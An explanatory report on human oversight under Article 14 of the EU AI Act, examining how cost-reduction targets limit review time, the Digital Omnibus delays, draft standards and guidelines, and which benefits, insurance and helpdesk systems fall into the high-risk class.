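# Human oversight of automated decisions under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and the pressure of cost-reduction targets

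## The AI Act, high-risk systems and cost-reduction targets

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be built so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Many organisations buy such systems to save staff time, but oversight takes staff time. For example, a policyholder sends a health insurer the bill for six weeks of physiotherapy. Software reads the bill, the doctor's letter and the policy, and proposes to refuse payment on the ground that the treatment was not medically necessary. An employee may read the letter and decide whether the proposal is right, or may confirm it after a glance. The refusal may also go out before anyone has looked at it. Who checks the claim, and for how long, depends partly on what the law requires and partly on how much the insurer planned to save when it bought the software.

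### Risk classes, providers and deployers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties depend mainly on what an AI system is for, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are legal only if they meet the Act's strictest requirements for permitted AI. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements. Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, gives chatbots as an example, because of the risk of impersonation or deceit. The remaining systems pose minimal or no risk, and the Act largely does not regulate them. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which many chatbots and document-reading tools run.

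A helpdesk bot that tells customers when the office opens must make clear that it is a machine, but few other requirements apply to it under the Act. The provider of a high-risk system has far more to do. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, first lists a risk-management process that runs through the system's whole life, then quality criteria for training data, and then technical documentation that must exist before the system reaches the market. Human oversight is one of the same set of requirements, which are set out in Articles 9 to 15.

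The Act splits responsibility between providers and deployers, both defined in Article 3. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority. If a software company sells a claims tool to a health insurer, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. An insurer that builds a tool under its own name for its own use is both. Public bodies can hold either role.

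Usually, then, one company designs the means of oversight, such as the screen that shows an employee the reasons for a proposed refusal, and another, the deployer, assigns its employees to do the overseeing. The deployer pays their wages, sets their daily quotas and has a savings target to meet.

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The sales material counts as much as the manual, so a vendor that describes its product as a document sorter in the manual but advertises it to welfare offices as a tool for deciding applications has stated both purposes.

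Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts with the software's intended purpose and the more basic question of whether it is an AI system at all. The legal definition requires that the system infer from its input how to produce a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The Commission warns that some automated decision-making does not meet this requirement and so falls outside the Act. A program that only executes rules written by an insurer's staff may be outside it, even if the program refuses many claims.

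### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class. Under the product route, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an AI system must meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is the Commission's example.

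Helpdesk and claims software will hardly ever count as high-risk by this route. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes this clearer by amending the meaning of "safety component" to be tighter. Software that serves only user assistance, service efficiency, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function.

The other route is Annex III, a closed list of stand-alone uses that includes software for scoring exams, sorting job applications and rating borrowers. The part closest to claims work is point 5, on essential services. According to the headings in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), point 5 covers eligibility for essential public benefits, creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's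 *Essential Services* guidance explains that public benefits are included because a decision to grant, deny, reduce, revoke or reclaim one can have a significant impact on a person's livelihood.

The refused physiotherapy bill does not clearly fit point 5, which mentions the pricing of health insurance but not the payment of claims. A listed use can also fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describes the high-risk category as "limited and proportionate", and much of what companies automate will fall outside it.

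### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. In the Omnibus, Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that other parts of the Act already apply: the first bans since February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the transparency duties for chatbots since August 2026.

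The Official Journal, where EU law takes its binding form, dates the Council's decision on the Omnibus to 29 June 2026, after Parliament's position of 16 June and before the signing on 8 July. The Omnibus was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for Annex III systems. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) also reported the Council's final approval on 29 June, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date.

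The legislators give their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Technical standards, the national authorities meant to enforce the Act and the arrangements for assessing compliance were all late. Companies would have had to meet the requirements without knowing in detail what satisfied them, and the European Parliament and Council expected this to raise implementation costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. They also wrote that they did not mean to lower the level of protection. The recitals cover the expense of complying under uncertainty. They do not discuss the wages of the people who oversee a system once it runs, which are the cost in the insurer's business case.

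The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that lawfully supplied one copy in time can go on selling identical copies. An insurer could install a claims tool in November 2027, leave the design unchanged and stay outside Article 14 even if the tool's use is on the list of high-risk uses. The exemption ends when the vendor significantly redesigns the product, and vendors may redesign AI software quite often. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

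### Harmonised standards

The missing standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no figures for minutes, cases or staff. Engineers and auditors look to harmonised standards for that kind of detail. The Commission described how AI standards are developed in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating the process. The Commission asks the recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard. It then reviews the standard and, if the review is favourable, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

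Publication there creates a legal presumption of conformity. As the European Commission explains in its standardisation request for the Act, authorities are to presume that a system which conforms to a published standard also meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. A provider may show compliance in some other way, but it then has to make the whole case itself. The presumption covers only the subject of the standard, so a provider that meets a standard on data documentation gets no presumption about human oversight.

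The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard to appear was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced at the end of July. It sets out the quality-management system that Article 17 requires providers to run. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. A week later, it was still the only harmonised standard for the Act.

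The standard that would bear on Article 14, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, lists it in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a public consultation that closed on 7 October 2026. A company designing a claims tool in late 2026 can read the draft, but following it brings no presumption of conformity.

### What cost programmes measure

Companies and agencies that automate helpdesks and claims usually measure their progress with a few figures. The deflection rate is the share of customer contacts closed without reaching a human agent. The straight-through processing rate is the share of cases handled from start to finish with no human step. Average handling time is the mean staff time per contact or case, normally including time spent writing notes afterwards. Cost per case is the total handling cost divided by the number of cases.

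All of these figures can improve while decisions get worse. A caller who gives up on the chatbot may count as deflected, and a wrongly refused claim that nobody looked at counts as straight-through processing. The figures reflect only the downside of having a reviewer, meaning an overseer who checks individual outputs. If the reviewer checks a proposed refusal before it goes out, the case no longer counts as straight-through, and the time spent is included in the average handling time.

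The saving from automation depends heavily on how long a reviewer spends on each proposal. Suppose a claims handler costs the insurer €36 an hour with overheads, or €0.60 a minute, and needs 12 minutes for a claim. Each claim then costs €7.20 in staff time. If software can assess the claim for €0.40 and a reviewer spends *r* minutes on each of its proposals, the new cost per claim in euros is 0.40 + 0.60 × *r*.

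| Review time per claim | Cost per claim | Change from €7.20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0.40 | −94% |
| 30 seconds | €0.70 | −90% |
| 2 minutes | €1.60 | −78% |
| 5 minutes | €3.40 | −53% |
| 12 minutes | €7.60 | +6% |

The price of the software has little effect on the total cost. Halving it would save the insurer 20 cents a claim, the cost of 20 seconds of a reviewer's time. At 100,000 claims a year, each minute of review per claim adds €60,000 to annual costs. Once the software is in place, review is the only large cost left to cut.

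The formula can also be used to calculate review time from a savings target. An insurer that commits to cutting the cost per claim by 80% can spend €1.44 on each, which leaves enough for 104 seconds of review after paying for the software. A target of 90% leaves 32 seconds. The target therefore fixes the review time without any manager having to judge that 32 seconds is long enough to read a doctor's letter and compare it with a policy.

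These are averages over all claims, and an insurer can spread the time unevenly. If the software proposes to refuse one claim in ten and the insurer lets the approvals through unchecked, 32 seconds per claim becomes five minutes and 20 seconds per refusal, which may well be enough for a simple case. A steep target can therefore still leave time for a proper check of the decisions that hurt people. But if the software starts to refuse one claim in five, the time for each refusal falls by half, even though the rise in refusals gives reviewers more reason to check whether something has gone wrong.

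The calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes. Some wrong refusals lead to complaints, appeals or lawsuits, which the insurer pays for later, often from another department's budget. In other cases, the patient never objects and pays for the physiotherapy themselves, so the refusal appears as a saving in the insurer's cost per case.

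## What Article 14 requires, clause by clause

The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 14 but did not change its wording. The European Commission's *Article 14* page labels passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and none of the article's five paragraphs has such a label. Paragraphs 1 to 3 set out the duty, its aim and the division of work between provider and deployer. Paragraph 4 lists five things that an overseer must be able to do. Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database.

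Suppose a city's benefits office uses software that reads applications for housing support and proposes to grant or refuse them. One applicant, who earns €740 a month, received €900 in back pay in March. The software counts the €900 as regular income, calculates a monthly income of €1,640, which is above the €1,500 limit, and proposes a refusal. A caseworker with a queue of other files oversees the software.

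### The duty and its aim

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop the system, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The caseworker's screen is therefore part of the legal requirement. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a second AI model that checks the first one's refusals may help the caseworker but cannot replace them.

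*'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (Enqvist, 2023) described the Commission's original proposal as the first general and sharply worded human oversight requirement for AI in European law. The paper examined what is to be overseen, when, and by whom. The final text makes it fairly clear that the overseers are the people to whom the deployer assigns the task. It is loose about timing, because "the period in which they are in use" covers a check before a refusal goes out, a check a week later, and a monthly look at the refusal rate.

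Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The risks covered include those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider that sells the benefits software as an aid to caseworkers can foresee that a short-staffed office will confirm the software's proposals without reading them. There is a good case for treating that as misuse, and if it is, the provider has to design against it.

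### Built-in measures and measures left to the deployer

Paragraph 3 describes two types of oversight measure. The provider builds the first type into the system before it reaches the market, where this is technically feasible. An example is a screen that shows which payments led to the proposed refusal. The provider identifies the second type, but the deployer carries it out. An example is a rule that a caseworker must read the whole file before confirming a refusal. The provider may rely on either type or both, as long as the measures are commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

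In both cases the provider identifies the measures, and it knows the software better than it knows the office. It may not know how many caseworkers the city employs or what daily quota their manager has set. It also has a commercial reason to prescribe little review, since every minute of review in the instructions reduces the saving it can promise.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), divides the work differently in its guideline on human oversight. Under the guideline, the deployer decides how much autonomy the system gets, and the provider supplies the technical mechanisms for each level. This fits the way offices buy software, but it is hard to reconcile with paragraph 3, under which the provider identifies even the measures that the deployer will carry out. The non-binding guideline came out of Spain's pilot for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test programme for companies.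 It is useful mainly because it names concrete measures. One of its two worked examples is a system that proposes aid for families, similar to the housing case.

### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system so that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The first, in point (a), is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies. The provider of the benefits software would have to document what it handles badly, such as irregular income, and build a view that shows how it is performing. AESIA recommends that the officials who grant aid receive information in natural language on whether the system follows the granting policy, how accurate its predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. They should also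 be able to see the details of every prediction and decision. Technicians need the same information in technical terms.

A caseworker who knows the software misreads irregular income has a reason to open the payslips when a cleaner's earnings double in March. A supervisor might notice the same fault through a cluster of refusals, because back pay often reaches many people at once, for example after a wage settlement.

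Point (b) requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, especially where the system makes recommendations, as the benefits software does. A provider might try to meet this with a warning on the login screen. AESIA suggests a forced-error mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its future users notice them. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official must recognise the error, mark it and enter the correct range. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments, because a planted error in live operation could lead to a real one, and pairs the exercise with training that ends in an assessment. The housing caseworker might work through 50 old applications, five with planted errors, and then learn how many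 of the five they missed.

Under point (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. AESIA recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, language adapted to the reader, and counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. In the cleaner's case, a counterfactual would be that the software would have proposed a grant if monthly income had been below €1,500. The caseworker can then see that the €900 decides the case and check what it was, whereas an eligibility score alone would not have revealed the mistake. AESIA also wants the system to explain to families why it turned them down and in what circumstances it would accept them.

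Point (d) requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system at all. A caseworker who disregards a proposal decides from the file as if the software had proposed nothing, and one who overrides it turns a proposed refusal into a grant. Reversing an output means undoing something that has already taken effect, so the provider needs to build a way to withdraw a refusal that the office has sent. Overseers must have these options "in any particular situation", which seems to rule out a design that locks the software's highest-confidence proposals. AESIA adds that the system should log both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. The office can use these logs to work out how often its caseworkers depart from the software, and in which kinds of case.

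The last ability, in point (e), is to intervene in the system's operation or to halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. For benefits software, a safe state would presumably mean that no more decisions go out, pending applications pass to caseworkers and existing payments continue. AESIA asks for a means of immediate deactivation whatever the system's autonomy, and mentions a business continuity plan to restore the process afterwards, which may well cost more than the stop button. An office that cut half its caseworkers after buying the software could still switch it off, but would then have too few caseworkers to work through the queue.

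VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German association of electrical engineers, lists two more duties for providers. They must build in constraints that the system cannot override, and the system should guide people on when and how to intervene. Neither duty is in Article 14's five paragraphs. Both come from recital 73, as reproduced in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the amendments marked. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create obligations of their own.

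### Whether a human must make the final decision

EURES (2026), the EU's job-mobility portal, told jobseekers in August 2026 that the Act does not let an AI tool decide who gets a job unless a qualified person is involved. Recruitment software and benefits software are both listed in Annex III and are subject to the same Article 14 requirements. If EURES were right, the city could not let its software refuse housing support on its own.

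The text does not support the claim. Paragraph 1 requires that people *can* oversee the system, and paragraph 4 that they are *able* to override it. Neither paragraph obliges anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when they use an Annex III system that makes decisions about them or assists in making them, which implies that some high-risk systems decide by themselves. Article 14 itself would therefore allow the benefits software to send out refusals unaided, provided that caseworkers can effectively monitor it, understand it, reverse its decisions and stop it.

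The legislators wrote a requirement for human confirmation into the law where they wanted one. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 26 bars police who run biometric identification on recorded material from taking a decision with adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output. This ban would be unnecessary if Article 14 already required a human decision in every high-risk case.

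EURES's statement to jobseekers may still be true of a particular employer or agency. A provider can name human confirmation as an oversight measure in the instructions for use, which the deployer then has to follow. Data protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. AESIA recommends that in high-risk uses a person should usually validate each action, even at high volume, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. For the aid system, it treats one-by-one validation as required, since the decision is not urgent and matters a great deal to the family. This is advice, though, and AESIA concedes that high volumes often make human intervention in every action impossible.

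According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, having a human decision-maker does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The class depends on what the system is for and the area in which the deployer uses it, and human involvement changes neither. Human oversight is a compliance requirement for high-risk systems.

### What the deployer owes under Article 26

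Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the benefits office, competence would include knowing the housing-support rules, such as how they treat back pay, and training would cover the office's software and its weaknesses. Authority would mean that the caseworker can grant an application the software proposed to refuse, without needing a manager's permission.

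The article does not define "necessary support" or mention time. A caseworker who wants more than 32 seconds for a file therefore has to argue that time is a form of support, or that nobody can exercise authority over a decision they have had no chance to read. Both arguments seem sound, but neither establishes how many minutes the caseworker should get. Paragraph 3 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

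Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If they have reason to think that it may present a risk as defined in the Act, even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the others in the supply chain and the authorities. A run of wrong refusals could therefore oblige the city to suspend use of the software as well as correct the individual cases. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal-governance rules of financial services law. An insurer under those rules would benefit, but it would still have to assign competent overseers.

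The deployer must keep the system's automatically generated logs, as far as it controls them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Six months may be short for a benefits office. If an applicant learns of a mistake late and appeals in the eighth month, the record of who confirmed the refusal, and how quickly, may no longer exist. Public authorities must also check that the system is in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and may not use it if it is missing.

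The instructions for use connect the provider's duties with the deployer's. Article 13, in Osborne Clarke's version of the text, requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions, including the technical means that help deployers interpret the output. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions and to use the same information in any impact assessment that data protection law requires. Article 27 adds a fundamental-rights impact assessment, which EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* summarises as a duty of deployers governed by public law. Before it first uses the software, the benefits office must describe in this assessment how it will implement the oversight measures in the instructions.

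An auditor can compare the instructions, the city's assessment and the logs. If the instructions call for a caseworker to read the full file, the city promises this in its assessment, and the logs show confirmations after 20 seconds, the city will find it hard to argue that it used the system as instructed. If the instructions contain only a general sentence about human review, the auditor has much less to compare, which is convenient for a deployer under pressure to save money.

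### A duty about design or about results

Lawyers and researchers disagree about what "effectively" adds. It may require the provider only to supply working means of oversight, or it may also require the provider to show that people using them catch wrong outputs. Under the first reading, a benefits system with a clear screen, a good manual and an override button would comply even if caseworkers confirmed every mistaken refusal.

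The wording of Article 14 favours reading it as a duty about design. The provider must design, develop and supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to act, but the overseers decide what to do. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, has written a chapter on the article for a 2026 commentary on the Act. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the chapter as saying that the provider has to build the conditions for effective oversight into the system. Fink groups the requirements under the overseers' authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. A provider can do a lot to help overseers understand the system, but their authority and working environment depend largely on the deployer, which makes it hard to hold the provider responsible for the outcome. Fink does not assume that these conditions guarantee good decisions, and warns that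 officials may have to answer for decisions they lacked the time and knowledge to influence.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. It lists seven for human oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. It classifies all seven as controls, meaning checks on processes and safeguards, rather than tests of how the system performs. Its list for technical robustness, by contrast, includes stress tests and simulated attacks. An assessor who used only the oversight list might never find out whether caseworkers notice errors.

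Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that oversight should be judged by its results, because paragraph 1 makes effectiveness the legal standard. They therefore reject the defence that point (b) requires a provider only to enable awareness of automation bias, and that the provider is not responsible for whether a particular overseer is in fact aware. If nobody has to assess whether a warning works, they argue, the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless. They add that, since awareness is meant to reduce automation bias, the occurrence of the bias could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed.

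They also criticise the wording. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the legislative history hardly explains why legislators chose automation bias. Awareness alone does not remove the bias. Psychologists associate it with factors such as tiredness, workload, task complexity, interface design and whether the person has to answer for the outcome. A caseworker trained on automation bias is still tired at the end of the afternoon with 40 files to go. A lighter workload might help more, but point (b) does not require one.

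Most of these factors are also outside the provider's control, although point (b) is addressed to the provider alone. Laux and Ruschemeier respond by reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the "necessary" competence, training and support of overseers include what they need to resist automation bias. They call this interpretation plausible, which is about as strong a claim as the text supports, since Article 26 never mentions the bias. They also warn that a provider anxious to comply could design the system to express doubt so often that overseers reject correct proposals. Those errors would harm both the deployer and the people whose applications the overseers wrongly decided.

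A duty about results is harder to enforce. A single wrong refusal rarely proves automation bias, because a caseworker may have misread the file for other reasons. Showing a pattern takes many decisions, and re-enacting an oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would review what the overseers had been told and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention. Regulators face a similar problem, because conventional compliance testing cannot easily handle requirements such as effective human oversight, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

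Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to judge the overseer's decision against. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from recruitment. A provider treats its software as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the provider's test by one person. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU non-discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's threshold. Benefits decisions raise this difficulty less often. The cleaner's payslip, for example, shows whether the €900 was back pay.

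The two readings differ less than they seem to. Paragraph 1 requires that people *can* effectively oversee the system, and this ability can be tested. Suppose trained caseworkers with enough time find nine out of ten planted errors in the benefits software. The provider then has good evidence that it met its duty, even though some errors will get through. If the caseworkers find only three after the city cuts their time to 30 seconds a file, the city is mainly at fault, under Article 26. If they find only three however much time they have, the design has failed, whatever controls it includes. On this view, the provider is not responsible for each missed error, but it does need evidence from people using the system. Courts have not settled the point, since the article does not apply yet.

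### The draft standard and the promised guidelines

Harmonised standards could settle part of this dispute in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirement changes with the evidence. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be best, but doubt that standard-setters will require such expensive tests for all high-risk systems. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper.

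Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. Earlier guidance from AESIA refers readers to prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and in February 2026 VDE still expected that draft to cover oversight, including the competence a deployer's staff would need. When prEN 18229-1 went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, its title mentioned only logging.

The table of contents that DIN has published for prEN 18229-3 is more specific than Article 14 on several points. It lists separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and another for the transition to a safe state. A clause on testing for automation bias follows the one on awareness of it, which suggests that the drafters did not think awareness was enough. The risk management clauses include ones on the reaction timeframe and on "overload and conflict", both directly relevant to how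 many files a caseworker can handle. The clauses on measures left to the deployer include one on limits to residual risk, which may restrict how much a provider can pass on to the deployer.

The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. None of these headings refers to approving each output in advance. Only the part on remote biometric identification has a clause on technically preventing the use of unreviewed outputs. This is consistent with reading Article 14 as not generally requiring a human decision, although headings are weak evidence of what the clauses require.

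In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission announced further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers, but said only that they would come "in the future". Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported the same plan on 19 May. The classification guidelines are not binding, and the later ones presumably will not be either. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule authoritatively on what "effectively" requires.

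## Which helpdesk and claims systems Article 14 covers

Most commercial helpdesk and claims software falls outside Article 14 because Annex III lists few of its uses. The list does not include bots that track parcels or process refunds, or tools that estimate the repair bill for a dented car. The main exceptions are software for public benefits, deciding who gets life or health insurance and at what price, handling emergency calls, and managing the helpdesk's own staff.

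The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed official account of the boundary. The guidelines are not binding, but market surveillance authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, says a provider that classifies its product differently would need a reasoned file to defend the choice. It also reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version had appeared by early December, so the classifications could still change.

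### Systems inside and outside the high-risk class

The table takes its examples from the European Commission's draft.

| What the system does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks whether a private health insurance claim is valid, or how much to pay | No | Claims management differs from assessing risk or setting premiums |
| Handles motor or home insurance claims | No | Point 5(c) covers only life and health insurance |
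| Handles complaints after a decision on a loan or on life or health insurance | No | It comes after the decision, provided that it does not assess the customer's credit again |
| Helps people fill in a credit application | No | It takes no part in the lender's assessment |
| Sends a benefits application to the right office or caseworker | No | It does not evaluate eligibility |
| Summarises medical reports or translates applications for a benefits caseworker | No | The use is on the list, but Article 6(3) exempts narrow and preparatory tasks |
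| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | Yes, point 5(a) | It evaluates eligibility, even if a caseworker decides |
| Flags sickness-benefit applications for a fraud check | Yes, point 5(a) | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Scores a borrower's creditworthiness | Yes, point 5(b) | The score can decide access to a loan, housing or a phone contract |
| Assesses life insurance applicants or sets health insurance premiums | Yes, point 5(c) | It assesses risk or sets a price for individuals |
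| Ranks calls to the emergency number 112 by urgency | Yes, point 5(d) | It decides who gets help first |
| Detects anger in a caller's voice | Yes, point 1(c) | It infers emotion from biometric data |
| Gives the most important shifts to the staff with the best ratings | Yes, point 4(b) | It allocates work on the basis of individual behaviour |

A bot for credit applicants can explain the terms on the form, and even tell applicants how a particular answer could affect their chance of approval, without becoming high-risk. It would become high-risk if the lender also used it to assess the applicants.

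### Public benefits

Point 5(a) covers software that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate a person's eligibility for essential benefits or services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The housing-support software that misread the cleaner's back pay is a clear case. If the city hires a call-centre company to take housing applications by phone, and the company's software assesses eligibility, that software is also high-risk because the company acts for the city. The European Commission interprets "benefits" to include sickness pay, childcare and help with access to energy, but not tax relief, which it does not regard as a benefit or service in itself.

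Some chatbots in a benefits office are high-risk and others are exempt. A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a specific application is high-risk, even though the caseworker remains responsible for the decision. If it only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, it is exempt as long as the caseworker has to review the information. A public chatbot that tells callers whether they qualify is harder to classify. It resembles the bot for credit applicants, which only helps people prepare. But if the city's own bot tells someone they earn too much, they may never apply, so there is a good argument that the bot has evaluated their eligibility.

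Whether a fraud check counts as high-risk depends heavily on who is paying. If a public authority's software flags an application for sickness benefit as suspicious and passes it to an investigator, the European Commission treats the software as high-risk, because the flag alone can delay or stop the payment. A private insurer's fraud detector for health claims is not high-risk if it is a separate system. Point 5(c) has no express exception for fraud detection, unlike point 5(b) on credit, but it covers risk assessment and pricing, and a separate detector does neither.

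Public bodies with a high-risk system must also complete paperwork that the others do not. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental-rights impact assessment. Once the template is final, deployers required to carry out an assessment must use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

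### The argument over insurance claims

Article 14 does not apply to the refused physiotherapy bill if the insurer is private. The European Commission says point 5(c) does not cover claims management in health insurance, including software that checks whether a claim is valid under the policy or calculates the amount to pay. It concedes that the outcome "might affect the enjoyment of the health insurance", but treats claims management as separate from risk assessment and pricing.

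The wording of point 5(c) supports the exclusion. Insurers assess risk by estimating how likely a person is to fall ill and what that would cost, whereas they check a claim to establish whether something the policy covers has already happened. Annex III is a closed list, so it is hard to stretch "risk assessment and pricing" to cover a third activity. A policyholder whose claim is refused also has a contract to rely on, unlike a person the insurer declined to cover.

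Other parts of the draft suggest otherwise. The European Commission defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to determine whether to "offer, deny, revoke or deliver" insurance services. It also justifies the classification partly because an assessment may affect how the insurer performs the contract. Paying claims is most of what an insurer does to perform a health insurance contract, so the definition seems to cover at least some of the work that the example then excludes.

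The two passages are compatible if the classification depends on whether a tool evaluates the patient's risk profile. A tool that compares a physiotherapy bill with a doctor's letter and a policy does not. If the same tool searched the patient's records for an undisclosed back problem and recommended cancelling the policy, it would probably be high-risk, because the draft counts revoking a policy or changing its terms as part of access to insurance. A claims tool that also calculates each patient's premium for the next year would be high-risk too, because a listed purpose does not have to be the system's only purpose, or even its main one.

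The potential harm makes the exclusion harder to defend. Life and health insurance is on the high-risk list because a badly designed system can have serious consequences for people's lives and health. A patient who cannot afford treatment after a wrong refusal may suffer as much as one who pays too high a premium. Systems that public bodies use to make similar decisions are high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of software that assesses applications for healthcare to determine whether an outside body should examine them in depth. It is high-risk even if a case handler decides whether to forward the application.

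A public health fund that used the insurer's software on the same physiotherapy bill could therefore fall under point 5(a), depending on whether the fund is a public authority. The draft borrows its test for this from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The test covers bodies that perform services of public interest and have special powers that private parties lack. The Commission's reading fits the text of Annex III better than it fits the list's purpose, because two patients with the same injury, bill and mistaken refusal could get different protection under the Act if one has a public insurer and the other a private one.

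*EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises the consultation response of the Actuarial Association of Europe, which represents the people who build insurers' risk models. The response covers pricing and risk models, not claims. The association wants the Commission to confirm that transparent statistical methods, such as mortality tables and generalised linear models, fall outside the definition of AI. Generalised linear models estimate an outcome by adding up weighted factors such as age and occupation. If the Commission agreed, many premium calculations would leave the high-risk class without any change to Annex III.

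The association also wants classification to depend on a system's autonomy and on human oversight, not on the line of business. Under the draft, however, human involvement does not affect the class. Hadjistyllis also reports a request to count an actuary's sign-off under Solvency II, the EU's rules for the financial soundness of insurers, as meaningful human oversight. Such a sign-off may be a good check on a pricing model as a whole, but it is less clear how it would help an applicant whose premium is wrong unless somebody also looks at individual cases.

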